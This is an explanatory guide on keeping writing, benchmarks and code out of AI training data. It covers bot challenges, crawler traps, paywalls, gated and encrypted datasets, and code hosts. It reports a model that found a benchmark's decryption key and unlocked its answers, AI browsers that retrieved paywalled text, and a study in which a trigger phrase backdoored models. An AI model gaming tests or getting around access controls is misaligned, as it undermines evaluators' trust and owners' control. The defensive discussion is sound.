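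In *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, Borisov gives a higher figure for one kind of page. The site was getting about 6 million requests a day for pages that each show a single code change, and Anubis blocked about two thirds of them, which would leave about 2 million getting through.

As with rate limits, stopping two thirds of requests may keep a server running but not keep text out of a training corpus, because scrapers that can solve the puzzle can still copy every page. A small blog is more likely to keep its text out, since bulk scrapers will probably move on when a page doesn't load.

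In September 2026, Iaso responded to faster solvers by announcing, in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, that the next version would offer a puzzle based on argon2id, a function that needs a lot of memory for each try. Graphics cards can run thousands of SHA-256 calculations side by side, but they have less of an advantage when every calculation needs its own block of memory. The new puzzle takes more resources to solve, but any scraper that solves it still gets in.

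### Setting up Anubis without losing search

In *Anubis*, the project's main page, Techaro calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response." It warns that Anubis may keep out useful bots such as the Internet Archive's, and suggests that most sites can get by with Cloudflare instead. Owners who install Anubis can list the bots they want to admit. They should check that the list includes the search crawlers they rely on and that anyone can fetch robots.txt without solving a puzzle. One visitor to Glade Art found that the challenge covered robots.txt too.

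Anubis's default rules also leave a gap because they mostly challenge visitors whose user agent contains "Mozilla", as nearly every browser's does. In the discussion that frontpage copied, a reader showed that kernel.org challenged a request with Chrome's user agent but served the page to one with the user agent of cURL, a download program. Iaso replied that the default is meant to keep useful automated programs working. Site owners who care more about stopping scrapers than about those programs can write stricter rules.

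Anubis needs regular updates, like any program exposed to the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62314* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let a visitor skip the challenge by adding a false address to the request. The flaw affected version 1.22.0 and later, until the developers fixed it in 1.26.0-pre1.

### Readers who can't pass

Proof of work puts the greatest burden on people with old or cheap devices. The puzzle takes them longer and uses up their battery, and they have to solve it again on every new site. Glade Art set its main pages to difficulty 8, and several people in the Hacker News discussion gave up. One waited two minutes for the progress bar to move, on a phone that managed 150,000 tries a second. At that speed, the average wait would have been about eight hours.

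Text-only browsers and feed readers, which collect new posts from blogs, generally can't attempt the puzzle at any difficulty because they don't run scripts. Zakaria includes screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people, in this group. But most screen readers work through an ordinary browser, so their users can usually pass if the waiting page makes clear what is happening.

Since 2025, Anubis has offered a challenge that doesn't need scripts. It tells the browser to reload the page after a moment, which ordinary browsers do automatically and many simple scrapers don't. Readers who turn scripts off can pass it, but a scraper's author can easily add the reload. The memory-intensive puzzle can lock out some readers because it uses WebAssembly, a browser technology that some people disable for security. Iaso worries about this in *I hate compilers*.

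Zakaria calculates that a million two-second challenges a day would take about 23 years of people's time every year. The million is an assumption, since nobody counts Anubis challenges worldwide.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that people are supposed to pass more easily than programs, such as picking out the squares of a picture that contain a bus. Ormandy points out that proof of work does the opposite, setting a task that is trivial for computers and impossible for people to do by hand.

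AI models can now recognise pictures well enough to pass many CAPTCHAs. In the March 2026 discussion, a developer building a rival bot-detection product described 388 attempts by three AI models at Google's reCAPTCHA v2.

| Model | Separate picture in each square | One object spread across several squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 1% |

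The models judged each square separately, so they missed the edges of objects that crossed from one square to the next. Another commenter suggested a simple fix, which was to show the model the whole picture at once. The right-hand column is a poor guide to what a CAPTCHA stops now, because all three models date from 2025 and much more capable ones have replaced them. Scrapers can also pay commercial services whose workers solve CAPTCHAs by hand.

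A CAPTCHA can still make bulk copying expensive. If each solution cost a tenth of a cent, copying a million separately protected pages would cost $1,000, compared with about a dollar for hash puzzles of difficulty 4. But few sites would ask readers to solve a picture puzzle on every page, and a scraper that needs only one solution a day would pay almost nothing.

Image puzzles also exclude blind people, and the usual alternative, typing words from a distorted recording, doesn't help someone who is also deaf. Puzzles can be hard for people with cognitive disabilities or anyone who can't use a mouse accurately. When the developer argued that people see a grid of pictures as one scene, a blind commenter replied that this was a finding about sighted people and asked how many humans the system should turn away to keep bots out.

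Newer services try to avoid showing readers a puzzle. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser's fingerprint and behaviour and runs small tests in the background, so most readers don't have to do anything. Cloudflare states that Turnstile meets level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for public websites. But the guidelines apply to the parts of the test that a reader sees and uses, and the hidden checks may still classify a person with an unusual browser as a bot.

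The University of North Carolina's libraries adopted Turnstile in 2025 after crawlers using residential IP addresses repeatedly brought down their catalogue. The staff had hoped to avoid anything like a CAPTCHA. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that server load returned to normal within hours. In the first four months, Turnstile disrupted legitimate users only twice.

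The libraries kept complaints low by using Turnstile sparingly. They challenged each visitor at most once a day and exempted people on the campus network. Only searches that used filters, such as language or subject, triggered a challenge, because these put the most strain on the server. After a Cloudflare challenge kept interrupting simple searches on a personal site, Willison (2026) similarly limited it to more complicated ones.

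A site owner who wants to reduce load can put challenges on only some pages, but an author who wants to keep essays out of training data needs them on the essays themselves. With this approach at North Carolina, a scraper could still open the catalogue's individual records without any test.

### Traps and decoy pages

A crawler trap serves pages that link to more pages, which the server generates on request, so a crawler that keeps following the links never finishes. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, generates such pages and sends them slowly to occupy the crawler for longer. It can also fill them with random text.

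In March 2025, Cloudflare launched a gentler crawler trap called AI Labyrinth, which customers on its free plan can also use. When Cloudflare suspects a visitor of unauthorised crawling, it adds hidden links to the site's pages. The links lead to AI-written pages on topics unrelated to the site. These pages present real scientific facts because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation. A visitor that follows several of the links is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses that information to recognise the same bot on other sites.

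Crawlers do enter traps, as the hundreds of thousands of daily requests to Glade Art's tar pit show. Casden and colleagues concluded that libraries had been building traps by accident. Their catalogue let readers combine filters in so many ways that crawlers had a practically endless supply of addresses to request. It received 15 searches combining "Finnish" and "Music" in all of November 2024, and 11,329 on 4 December alone.

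The libraries used this to detect bots. They banned any address outside the campus network that combined more filters than a person was likely to use, setting the limit between 8 and 12. Requests fell 81%, from 3.6 million in the week before the ban to 673,000 in the week after, and only one user reported a problem in five months. But the crawlers adapted within about a month by using fewer filters and more addresses.

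There is much less evidence that a trap keeps a crawler away from the real pages. Crawlers often start from the home page and from addresses that other sites link to, which are mostly real. If a site has 100 real pages and 9,900 decoys, a crawler that collects 1,000 pages this way might well get all 100 real ones before it reaches the decoys, whereas one that chose pages at random would get only 10 on average. Many crawlers also limit how many pages they take from one site, which stops them from getting stuck in the trap indefinitely.

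Traps also use their owners' server capacity, and the owners pay to serve pages that nobody reads. A site that receives 300,000 trap requests a day and takes ten seconds to answer each one has about 35 connections open on average. A large server can easily handle that load, but a small one might struggle.

Nepenthes's developer warns that a site using the trap will probably disappear from search results, because the program can't distinguish search crawlers from training crawlers. Site owners can reduce the risk by disallowing the trap's addresses in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter it. They also need to hide the links from screen readers and keyboard navigation, because a link that is merely invisible on the screen can still lead a blind reader into the trap.

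### Text altered to spoil training

Some writers want to go further and make their text harm models trained on it. The idea comes partly from Nightshade, a tool that makes barely noticeable changes to a picture's pixels so that a model trained on the picture learns to mistake one kind of object for another. The blog essay *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* asks how writers could do the same with text.

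Text is harder to alter unnoticed than a picture, because replacing a word changes what people read, whereas millions of pixels can each change a little. Writers can put the altered material where readers won't see it, for example in hidden text aimed at language models, or publish visible nonsense or falsehoods. The essay favours hidden text and considers scattering false statements around the site more effective, though its author doubts that either would achieve much and expects AI companies to develop safeguards.

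The usual steps in building a corpus remove much of this material. In a pipeline like FineWeb's, text extraction may drop a hidden passage, and the quality filters catch most gibberish. If a filter rejects the whole page, the author has kept it out of that corpus. If the pipeline removes only the altered passage, the model still trains on the genuine text. Well-written falsehoods are more likely to survive, but they are also the most likely to mislead people.

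In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 specially written documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The models otherwise worked normally. This was a security test with a narrow goal, and it doesn't show that altered blog posts would make a model worse in general or persuade its developer to stop collecting them.

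The main ethical argument for spoiling text is that AI companies take work without asking, so they can't complain about what it contains. However, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in collecting the text, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine. False statements can also reach readers through search results, archives and quotations. Universities and small non-profit projects that train models on public text have fewer resources for cleaning it than the large companies the writer wants to deter.

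The legal risks depend on the country and on what the author does. Computer misuse laws, including those in the United States and the United Kingdom, can apply to people who deliberately damage someone else's system. An author could argue that the crawler came uninvited and took an ordinary public page, but evidence that the author designed the text to cause damage would weaken that defence. A false statement about a real person could be defamatory even if the author meant it only for machines. Hidden text carries a more immediate risk, because Google's spam policies prohibit hiding text to manipulate rankings, and a site that Google wrongly suspects of this could lose its place in search results.

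## Logins, reader lists and encrypted files

A publisher can limit who may open a text, whereas refusals, blocks and challenges all leave it on a public page. Limiting access doesn't necessarily mean giving up a large audience. Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, lets writers restrict a story to people with an account, and it announced in April 2026 that it had reached 10 million users (Archive of Our Own, 2026).

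Some AI developers have promised to respect such limits. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, ClaudeBot collects pages that anyone can open and doesn't access password-protected ones. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a similar statement covering any page that requires a sign-in. OpenAI makes a weaker promise in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, where it says it doesn't "intentionally" gather data from sources "known to be behind paywalls". It may well not know about a small newsletter's paywall.

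### Unlisted addresses

The lightest restriction is to put the text at an address that no public page links to. Crawlers won't find it by following links, and readers need only the address.

The address has to be hard to guess. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Numbered addresses are easy to guess because a scraper can count through them. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by the Hugging Face user nyuuzyou, describes a collection of about 12.6 million public stories with work numbers between 1 and 63,200,000.

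An unlisted page, or an online document shared with "anyone with the link", stops being secret once a reader posts the link somewhere public. Anthropic's notice includes "publicly shared documents" among the material ClaudeBot collects. A page's owner can add a `noindex` header, which asks search engines not to list the page. A random address hides a page better than a secret subdomain, because subdomain names often appear in public logs of security certificates.

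### Free registration

If a page requires a login, the server checks for a valid session cookie before it sends the text. This stops any crawler without an account. It also makes rate limits more effective, because a scraper that spreads its requests over 2,000 household IP addresses still counts as one reader if it uses one account.

Requiring a login can protect works from scraping, as it did on Archive of Our Own. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a wiki page written by fans, reports that the scraper took all the unlocked works in its range but not the locked ones, which only logged-in users can read. Many writers then locked their works. The site already used rate limits, but they evidently didn't prevent the scrape.

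Hugging Face disabled the dataset after a takedown notice. Its page still shows 2,244 downloads in a month, so other people may have kept copies.

A scraper can also register for an account. *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, from the non-profit that runs Archive of Our Own, the Organization for Transformative Works, suggests the members-only setting but describes it as offering only "some protection against large-scale scraping." Site owners can make mass registration harder by confirming email addresses and limiting how much a new account can read.

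Requiring registration removes the text from search results and puts off casual visitors. It works well on Archive of Our Own because many readers already have accounts. People are less likely to register with an unfamiliar blog to read one essay, and the blogger would also have to keep readers' email addresses secure.

### Paywalls that hide text and paywalls that withhold it

A paid subscription makes each scraping account more expensive, but only if the server withholds the text from everyone else. Many news sites use a script-based paywall, which sends the whole article to every visitor and then covers it up. The page might look like this:

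```
<div class="article">The full text of the article ...</div>
<script>
  // If the reader isn't a subscriber, cover the article
</script>
```

A paywall that uses a script to cover the article doesn't stop the simplest kind of scraper, which runs no scripts. The scraper saves the HTML, and the corpus builder's extraction program finds the full text in it.

A server-enforced paywall checks for a subscription before sending an article, and sends non-subscribers only the opening paragraphs. They can't get the rest by running or ignoring scripts, because the server never sends it to them.

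Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) tested two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, on a 9,000-word subscriber article in MIT Technology Review, which uses a script-based paywall. Both retrieved the full text. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that they couldn't access the article because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers. According to MediaPost, another outlet later repeated the test and the browsers refused. The refusal may reflect a change in the browsers, so it isn't evidence of a stronger paywall.

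In August 2025, Google updated its advice for site owners to warn that hiding paywalled text with a script "isn't a reliable way to limit access to the content" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls*, 2025).

Owners can check their own paywall by downloading an article without logging in and searching for a phrase from its last paragraph:

```
curl -s https://example.com/essay | grep -c "phrase from the last paragraph"
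```

A result of 1 or more means the server sent the ending to a visitor who hadn't paid. A result of 0 is less conclusive, because the HTML may break up the phrase or the server may have refused cURL. The owner should also check the site's RSS feed, print version and newsletter archive, which may carry the full text.

Two common exceptions weaken even a server-enforced paywall. Some publishers send Googlebot the full article so that it appears in search results, and a scraper posing as Googlebot gets the same copy unless the server checks the scraper's IP address. Others let each visitor read a few articles free. A scraper can look like a new visitor each time by discarding its cookies and, if necessary, changing its IP address.

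Google's *Flexible Sampling general guidance* describes both free quotas and "lead-in" access, which shows everyone the beginning of an article. A lead-in protects better against scrapers because the rest of the article stays on the server. Tighter limits can reduce search visibility, though. Google reports that in its experiments with publishers, restricting access could unintentionally affect an article's ranking.

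### Approving each reader

A publisher can go further and admit only people on a list. On Hugging Face, the owner of a dataset can make it "gated" by turning on access requests. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, readers must share their username and email address, and the owner can add questions to the form. Access goes to individuals, not whole organisations.

The owner can approve access requests automatically or one at a time. Automatic approval amounts to free registration, since anyone with an account gets in. *Access to gated repositories*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, discusses an undocumented way to request access from a program, although the documentation tells people to use a browser. A scraper could use the same method. Manual approval takes more work but lets the owner check who is asking.

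Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes how an owner can withdraw a person's access and download a report of access requests. Withdrawal stops future downloads but doesn't affect copies the person already has. The dataset's description page stays public, so it shouldn't quote anything the owner wants to protect.

### Encrypted downloads

Nobody can read an encrypted archive without the password, including the host or a crawler that copies the file. Readers have to download the archive and ask for the password, and they can't search or quote its contents before unlocking it. If the owner loses the password, the archive is useless.

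Some researchers protect their text with a password but print the password in the public instructions. This keeps the text away from bulk crawlers, which don't try passwords, but not from anything that can follow the instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model found a test's decryption key in public code and unlocked all 1,266 answers.

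Encrypting a file guarantees little if the password is public, as happened with GPQA, a widely used science test. Its makers released it as an encrypted file with the password in the instructions, and also as a gated dataset whose readers agree not to post the questions online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four base models, which haven't yet been tuned to follow instructions, would recite test questions that weren't in their prompts. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 34.6% of the main GPQA set, counting only items where the question, all the answer options and the correct answer matched. The other three models recited none of it. The experiment can't show how the questions reached Baidu, but a reader may have reposted them without encryption.

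### Letting researchers read what models shouldn't

Leaked test questions can change which model appears best. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

Test makers can reduce how much they have to protect. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, keeps all its scored questions private and publishes its method, its results and sample questions that were never part of the test. Test makers can also release the questions but keep the answers private. *DEP* (2026) describes a system in which researchers send a model's responses to the test maker's server for marking, so they never receive the answer key.

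Turner, Khullar and colleagues (2025) introduced a free program called easy-dataset-share in *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers*. The program sets up a download page protected by Cloudflare's Turnstile and packages the dataset with a robots.txt file, terms that forbid training, canary strings, and a hash for detecting changes to the files. They estimate that setup takes less than 30 minutes.

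Turner and colleagues warn that the tool won't stop sophisticated scrapers, which can pay a service a tiny sum to get past Turnstile. The version they announced also let visitors download the data without agreeing to the terms. They suggested adding a checkbox and a Google login. The tool therefore suits a dataset that its owner would prefer to keep out of training, but not one that must stay secret.

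Secrecy also only partly protects a test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five ways a model can get a misleadingly high score, and argue that a private question set prevents only one. For example, a model may still have trained on the articles the questions were written from, or on very similar questions.

Models that search the web can also find answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that one such system retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions it attempted from MedMCQA, an older medical test. Publishers of test questions should therefore keep them off public pages, even pages that the operators of training crawlers have agreed not to crawl.

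### Releasing a 200-question evaluation

Suppose a research group has written 200 questions about laboratory safety and wants 20 outside teams to test models with them. The group could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 50 questions at random to hold back, and prepare the other 150 for the outside teams. Write ten new questions for the public description page.
2. Put the questions and answers in separate files. Add a canary string to each file and a licence that forbids training and reposting.
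3. Encrypt the folder and calculate the archive's hash, so that readers can check that they have the right version.
4. Upload the archive to a gated dataset with manual approval. Ask applicants for their institution, their purpose and the services they plan to use.
5. Send each approved team the password in a private message, never through the dataset's page.
6. Log out and try to download the archive. The attempt should fail.

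These commands carry out the third step:

```
7z a -t7z -p -mhe=on evaluation.7z evaluation/
sha256sum evaluation.7z
```

The `-p` option asks for a password, and `-mhe=on` encrypts the file names as well as the contents.

The licence should also cover using AI models to mark answers, because the marking model receives both the question and the solution. *QuArch* (2025), a test about computer design, requires researchers to run the marking model on their own machines or use a service that guarantees it won't train on the inputs. Its software keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory. Teams should also turn off web search, which could send the questions to a search company.

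The group can use the 50 held-back questions to look for leaks. If a new model gets 80% of the shared questions right but only 60% of the held-back ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 35 points, so the model has probably seen some of the shared questions. If it instead gets 70% of the held-back questions right, the interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, and the gap could be due to chance. With only 50 held-back questions, the group may miss a small leak.

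*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a closed model through its developer's normal service sends the developer the questions as plain text, and that even a promise not to keep logs can be broken by accident. The paper proposes running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The developer loads the model and the test maker loads the questions. Both can check a signed fingerprint of the software beforehand, and the test maker receives only overall scores.

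The test makers tried using an enclave to test one of Google's Gemini models on private safety questions. An enclave protects the questions as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together to break it. Google supplied both the model and the cloud in this trial, so the test makers depended heavily on the chip manufacturers. Most small groups couldn't arrange such a test and will usually have to rely on a contract instead. They should also replace their private questions from time to time.

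### What the host may do with the text

A login keeps out other companies' crawlers, but the company hosting the text can usually still read it. Whether that company may train on the text or sell it for training depends on its terms and on privacy law. Anthropic's notice lists "non-public datasets obtained from businesses" among its sources, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists data obtained through partners.

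Well-known services have taken different positions:

| Service | Announced position | Date | Choice for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Google doesn't train Gemini on people's messages | November 2025 | None needed |
| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft doesn't train large language models on customers' data in apps such as Word | November 2024 | None needed |
| LinkedIn | Trains on profiles and public posts, but not private messages | November 2025, for the EU and UK | A setting that allows training unless the user turns it off |
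| Facebook and Instagram | Meta trains on adults' public posts, but not private messages between friends | April 2025, for the EU | An objection form |
| WordPress.com and Tumblr | May share public posts with AI companies | February 2024 | A setting for each site |
| Reddit | Licenses public posts to Google and OpenAI | 2024 | No individual opt-out |

These positions can change, and some were stated in reply to rumours. Such statements protect users less than a contract does. Before uploading anything sensitive, an author should search the current terms for "train", "machine learning", "sublicense" and "improve our services", and save a dated copy. A right to "improve our services" may be broad enough to include training.

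Hosts in the table also tend to treat public and private text differently. The four services that train on or share users' posts announced this only for public posts. Making a post private may therefore keep it from the host's own models as well as from crawlers. Encrypting a file before uploading it is safer, because the host never has the text and can't use it under any terms.

A newsletter platform stores the original of each issue, and each subscriber's email provider stores a copy under its own terms. A platform setting against AI crawlers has no effect on the emailed copies.

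### Leaks through readers

Every approved reader can copy the text, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of making the text public, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 10% for a team of 20 and 92% for a mailing list of 500.

Most readers who leak a text probably don't mean any harm. Someone might put a test question in a public bug report, or save a members-only essay in a shared folder that anyone can open. An owner can trace a leak with canary tokens, which make each reader's copy slightly different. If the instructions have five places with two possible wordings each, there are 2⁵, or 32, versions, enough for the 20 teams in the example. But two readers who compare copies could discover the method, and it identifies the source only after the text has leaked.

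Readers also paste text into chatbots to summarise or translate it. According to its notice, Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user has opted in, if the user submits it as feedback, or if the company flags it for breaking its usage policy. A reader who has turned training off could still expose a confidential document to training by sending feedback on a bad summary of it.

AI browsers make such leaks easier because the reader doesn't have to paste anything. Columbia Journalism Review notes that once a subscriber has logged in, an AI browser can read whatever the subscriber can, even behind a server-enforced paywall. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it said it wouldn't train on pages people viewed unless they opted in, and wouldn't train on pages that had blocked its crawler, GPTBot. A publisher should therefore keep blocking GPTBot in robots.txt even if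 every page requires a login.

Since the server can't reliably recognise these browsers, the publisher has to ask readers for help. The publisher can state at the top of the document whether readers may use AI tools with it and, if so, which settings they need. This notice should name summaries, translation and AI browsers, because many people wouldn't think of these as sharing the text with anyone.

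## Publishing source code

People can read an essay on its author's website, but they generally need their own copy of source code to use it. Git, the program most software projects use to record changes, makes this copy with the command `git clone`, which downloads a project's files and their history. Many authors also publish through a host such as GitHub, whose robots.txt they can't edit. Authors who want to keep public code out of training data therefore have to deal with copies in many places they don't control.

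### The copies of one repository

Suppose a programmer puts a small library for predicting tides in a public GitHub repository, which is a project folder with a history of its changes. In the README, a file that introduces the project, the programmer asks AI developers not to train on the code.

| Copy | Who makes it | What happens to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Anyone who wants to use or change the code | The README and licence come along, but no robots.txt rule does |
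| Fork (a copy in another user's account) | Any GitHub user | The same, and a refusal added later appears only if the fork's owner updates the fork |
| Package on a registry such as PyPI or npm, from which programmers install it | Usually the author | The README and licence usually come along |
| Software Heritage | The archive's own software | The README and licence come along |
| Code dataset | A research group or AI developer | The README and the code usually become separate documents |

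Software Heritage is a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016 to preserve all public source code. It copies repositories from GitHub, GitLab and many smaller hosts without waiting for authors to submit them. In 2023, it published principles for training models on the archive, under which developers should release the models openly, identify the training data and let authors exclude their code before training starts. These principles don't bind a company that clones the same code from GitHub.

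An author can keep a refusal attached to the code by repeating it at the top of every file:

```
# SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-3.0-or-later
# The author asks AI developers not to train on this file.
```

The first line names the licence in a standard format that scanning programs recognise. The second line is a request, so it adds no condition to the licence, and it works only if a dataset builder looks for it.

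Deleting the original repository leaves most of the copies in place. Under GitHub's terms, the permissions an author grants end when the author removes the content, unless other users have forked it. Making a repository private doesn't hide its existing public forks. In 2024, the company Truffle Security showed that people could still view commits from some deleted repositories through a surviving fork if they knew or guessed the commits' identifiers.

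Package registries restrict deletion because other programs depend on their packages. On npm, an author can withdraw a new package with few restrictions for 72 hours, after which stricter conditions apply. The public mirror for the Go programming language can keep supplying a release after its repository has disappeared.

### What GitHub, GitLab and smaller hosts may do with code

GitHub's current terms took effect in April 2026. They treat public code, private code and the data from its coding assistant, Copilot, differently.

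| Material | May GitHub and Microsoft train on it? | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a public repository | Yes | No, except by removing it or making it private |
| Code stored in a private repository | No | No need |
| Prompts, suggestions and surrounding code from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes | Yes, in the account's settings |
| The same data from Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | No need |

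The switch is in the settings under "Privacy". The terms state that it has no effect on code in public repositories, so it is not a general refusal. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that anyone who had already turned off the earlier product improvement setting stays opted out. A new opt-out applies only to data from the day it is made onward.

Using Copilot in a private repository can expose part of its code to AI training. GitHub promises not to train on private code "at rest", meaning code stored there. But while someone is using Copilot, the data it collects can include the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the repository's structure, according to GitHub's announcement of the policy. Each user controls only their own setting, so an author who has opted out would also need to ask collaborators on a private project to do the same.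 Repositories that belong to an enterprise are exempt.

GitHub's terms also leave other companies free to use public repositories in any lawful way. Under one clause, if an AI developer with at least 700 million monthly users collects public GitHub content to train a commercial model, it gives up any right to stop GitHub from collecting public data from the developer's services. The clause strengthens GitHub's bargaining position but gives programmers no control over how their code is used.

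A private repository keeps out crawlers and strangers, but also potential users and contributors. Some authors compromise by keeping the source private and using a separate public repository for documentation, bug reports and finished programs. On GitLab, an owner can do this within one project by leaving the issue tracker open and limiting the code to members.

GitLab's documentation stated in 2025 that neither GitLab nor its AI suppliers train generative models on private data. That promise doesn't cover public projects, which anyone can clone.

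Codeberg, a non-profit host based in Germany, makes a broader promise. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that Codeberg's members voted in July 2026 that it would never use hosted code or user data to train generative AI. SourceHut, a small host that charges its users, takes a similar position in *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025), which rules out selling access to AI companies and proposes terms that would prohibit bulk collection for training.

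SourceHut's proposed terms would still allow archives and open-access researchers to copy public code, and a dataset builder could then get it from the archive. Moving to one of these hosts ends GitHub's contractual right to train on future work, but it doesn't stop outsiders from cloning a public repository.

### Opting out of The Stack

The Stack is a large public dataset of source code from BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. For the first version, in 2022, BigCode downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories and kept files under permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the code. For The Stack v2, in 2024, BigCode took the code from Software Heritage and also kept files for which it found no licence.

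The Stack v2 includes code without a licence, although such code gives others the fewest rights because its author hasn't granted permission to copy it. It leaves out code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source. An author who wants to keep code out of The Stack is therefore better off with a clear copyleft licence than with none.

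Authors can also ask BigCode to remove their code:

1. Enter a GitHub username in BigCode's online tool, "Am I in The Stack?", which lists that user's repositories in the dataset.
2. Choose the repositories to remove and submit a request from the same GitHub account, which shows that the request comes from the account's owner.
3. Wait for BigCode to check the request and leave the repositories out of a later version.

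Few people had opted out when BigCode trained its StarCoder2 models on The Stack v2. BigCode removed 1,561 repositories (22,066 files) belonging to 91 users and organisations, from a dataset of about 3 billion files. Many programmers had probably never heard of the opt-out tool, so the low number doesn't show that the rest were happy to be included.

An opt-out doesn't remove code from copies of the dataset that people have already downloaded. The dataset's terms require them to switch to the newest version, but BigCode has no practical way to check that they have. An opt-out also doesn't change models already trained on an older version. It covers only the author's own repositories, so a copy of a file in someone else's fork can remain in the dataset.

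The code also stays in Software Heritage, and other dataset builders don't have to consult BigCode's opt-out list. Opting out takes only a few minutes, so it is still worthwhile for anyone who doesn't want their code in the dataset.

### What crawlers do to a Git website

Some programmers run their own Git server, which lets them write its robots.txt and block crawlers. But a program such as cgit, which displays repositories as web pages, usually builds each page when someone requests it. It can show any file at any point in the project's history, or the differences between any two versions, so even a small repository has an enormous number of possible pages.

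*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports that the main Linux repository on kernel.org contains about 1.48 million commits, or recorded changes, and that the site has 922 forks of it. One page for each commit in each fork would come to nearly 1.4 billion pages. Roughly 2 million requests a day get past the site's defences, and at that rate scrapers would need almost two years to read every page. Most of the pages would duplicate a history that scrapers could download once with `git clone`.

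Building these pages for scrapers keeps 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores busy, more than all legitimate visits require, including clones. Ryabitsev estimates that about 2% of requests are legitimate, but can't tell for certain which visitors are people.

Small servers have less capacity to spare. The owner of a site hosted on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, reports in *Why you can’t access my git frontend* (2026) that crawlers raised processor use from 5% of one core to 100% of every core. Pages that had loaded in milliseconds took 30 seconds.

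### How the hosts responded

In March 2025, SourceHut (2025) blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, and put the crawler trap Nepenthes on the addresses that attracted the most crawlers. It then put its Git web pages behind Anubis, a program that makes visitors' browsers solve a proof-of-work puzzle. Logged-in users skipped the puzzle, and cloning worked as before. After a week of disruption, SourceHut considered the matter closed. Seventeen months later, *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs* (DeVault, 2026) still listed AI crawlers as a cause of outages.

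GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, also installed Anubis. Its administrator Bart Piotrowski reported in 2025 that, over two and a half hours, only about 3% of 81,000 requests passed the puzzle. GNOME was satisfied with the results but later decided to move its bot checks to Fastly, a delivery network that sponsors the project. According to Phoronix's *GNOME Infrastructure Now Battling Bots & AI Scrapers Using Fastly*, GNOME had also begun sending some visitors to copies of its code on GitHub. This reduces the load on GNOME's servers, but it sends those visitors to a site whose owner may train on the code.

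Anubis kept scrapers away from kernel.org for a few months, and making its puzzle harder worked for a few months more. Ryabitsev is now turning off features that create large numbers of URLs, and expects visitors without an account to lose some functions.

Codeberg's administrators have also had to add limits. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues acknowledge that these limits sometimes obstruct legitimate users and that building them takes time away from improving the service.

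Some owners of personal sites have stopped hosting their public code themselves. *Saying Goodbye to my Git Server's CGit Frontend* (Wernick, 2026) describes closing a public site after eight years and moving the code to SourceHut and Codeberg. Wernick's private server now automatically copies public projects to other hosts, which makes it easier to move again. In an online discussion, koverstreet (2025, *Too many ways to configure networking*) reported turning off cgit and directing people to a GitHub copy. Another participant installed Anubis in ten minutes and found that cloning still worked.

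### Closing the costly pages

An owner can also require a login for the pages that take the most work to build and leave the rest open. Gitea, a free program for running a small code host, has a setting for this in its configuration file:

```
[service]
REQUIRE_SIGNIN_VIEW = expensive
```

Gitea has a setting, which it describes as experimental, that makes visitors log in to browse old versions of a project's files but still lets them read the project's front page and download releases without an account. The value `true` requires a login for every page. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has begun requiring a login for some pages of its GitLab site because of abusive anonymous traffic.

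After changing the setting, the owner should log out and try to open a page showing an old commit, which should lead to the login form. A clone should still succeed:

```
git clone https://git.example.com/name/project.git
```

This arrangement has drawbacks. Programmers often link to a particular line of code in bug reports, and people who follow those links now need an account. Search engines can also no longer index the closed pages.

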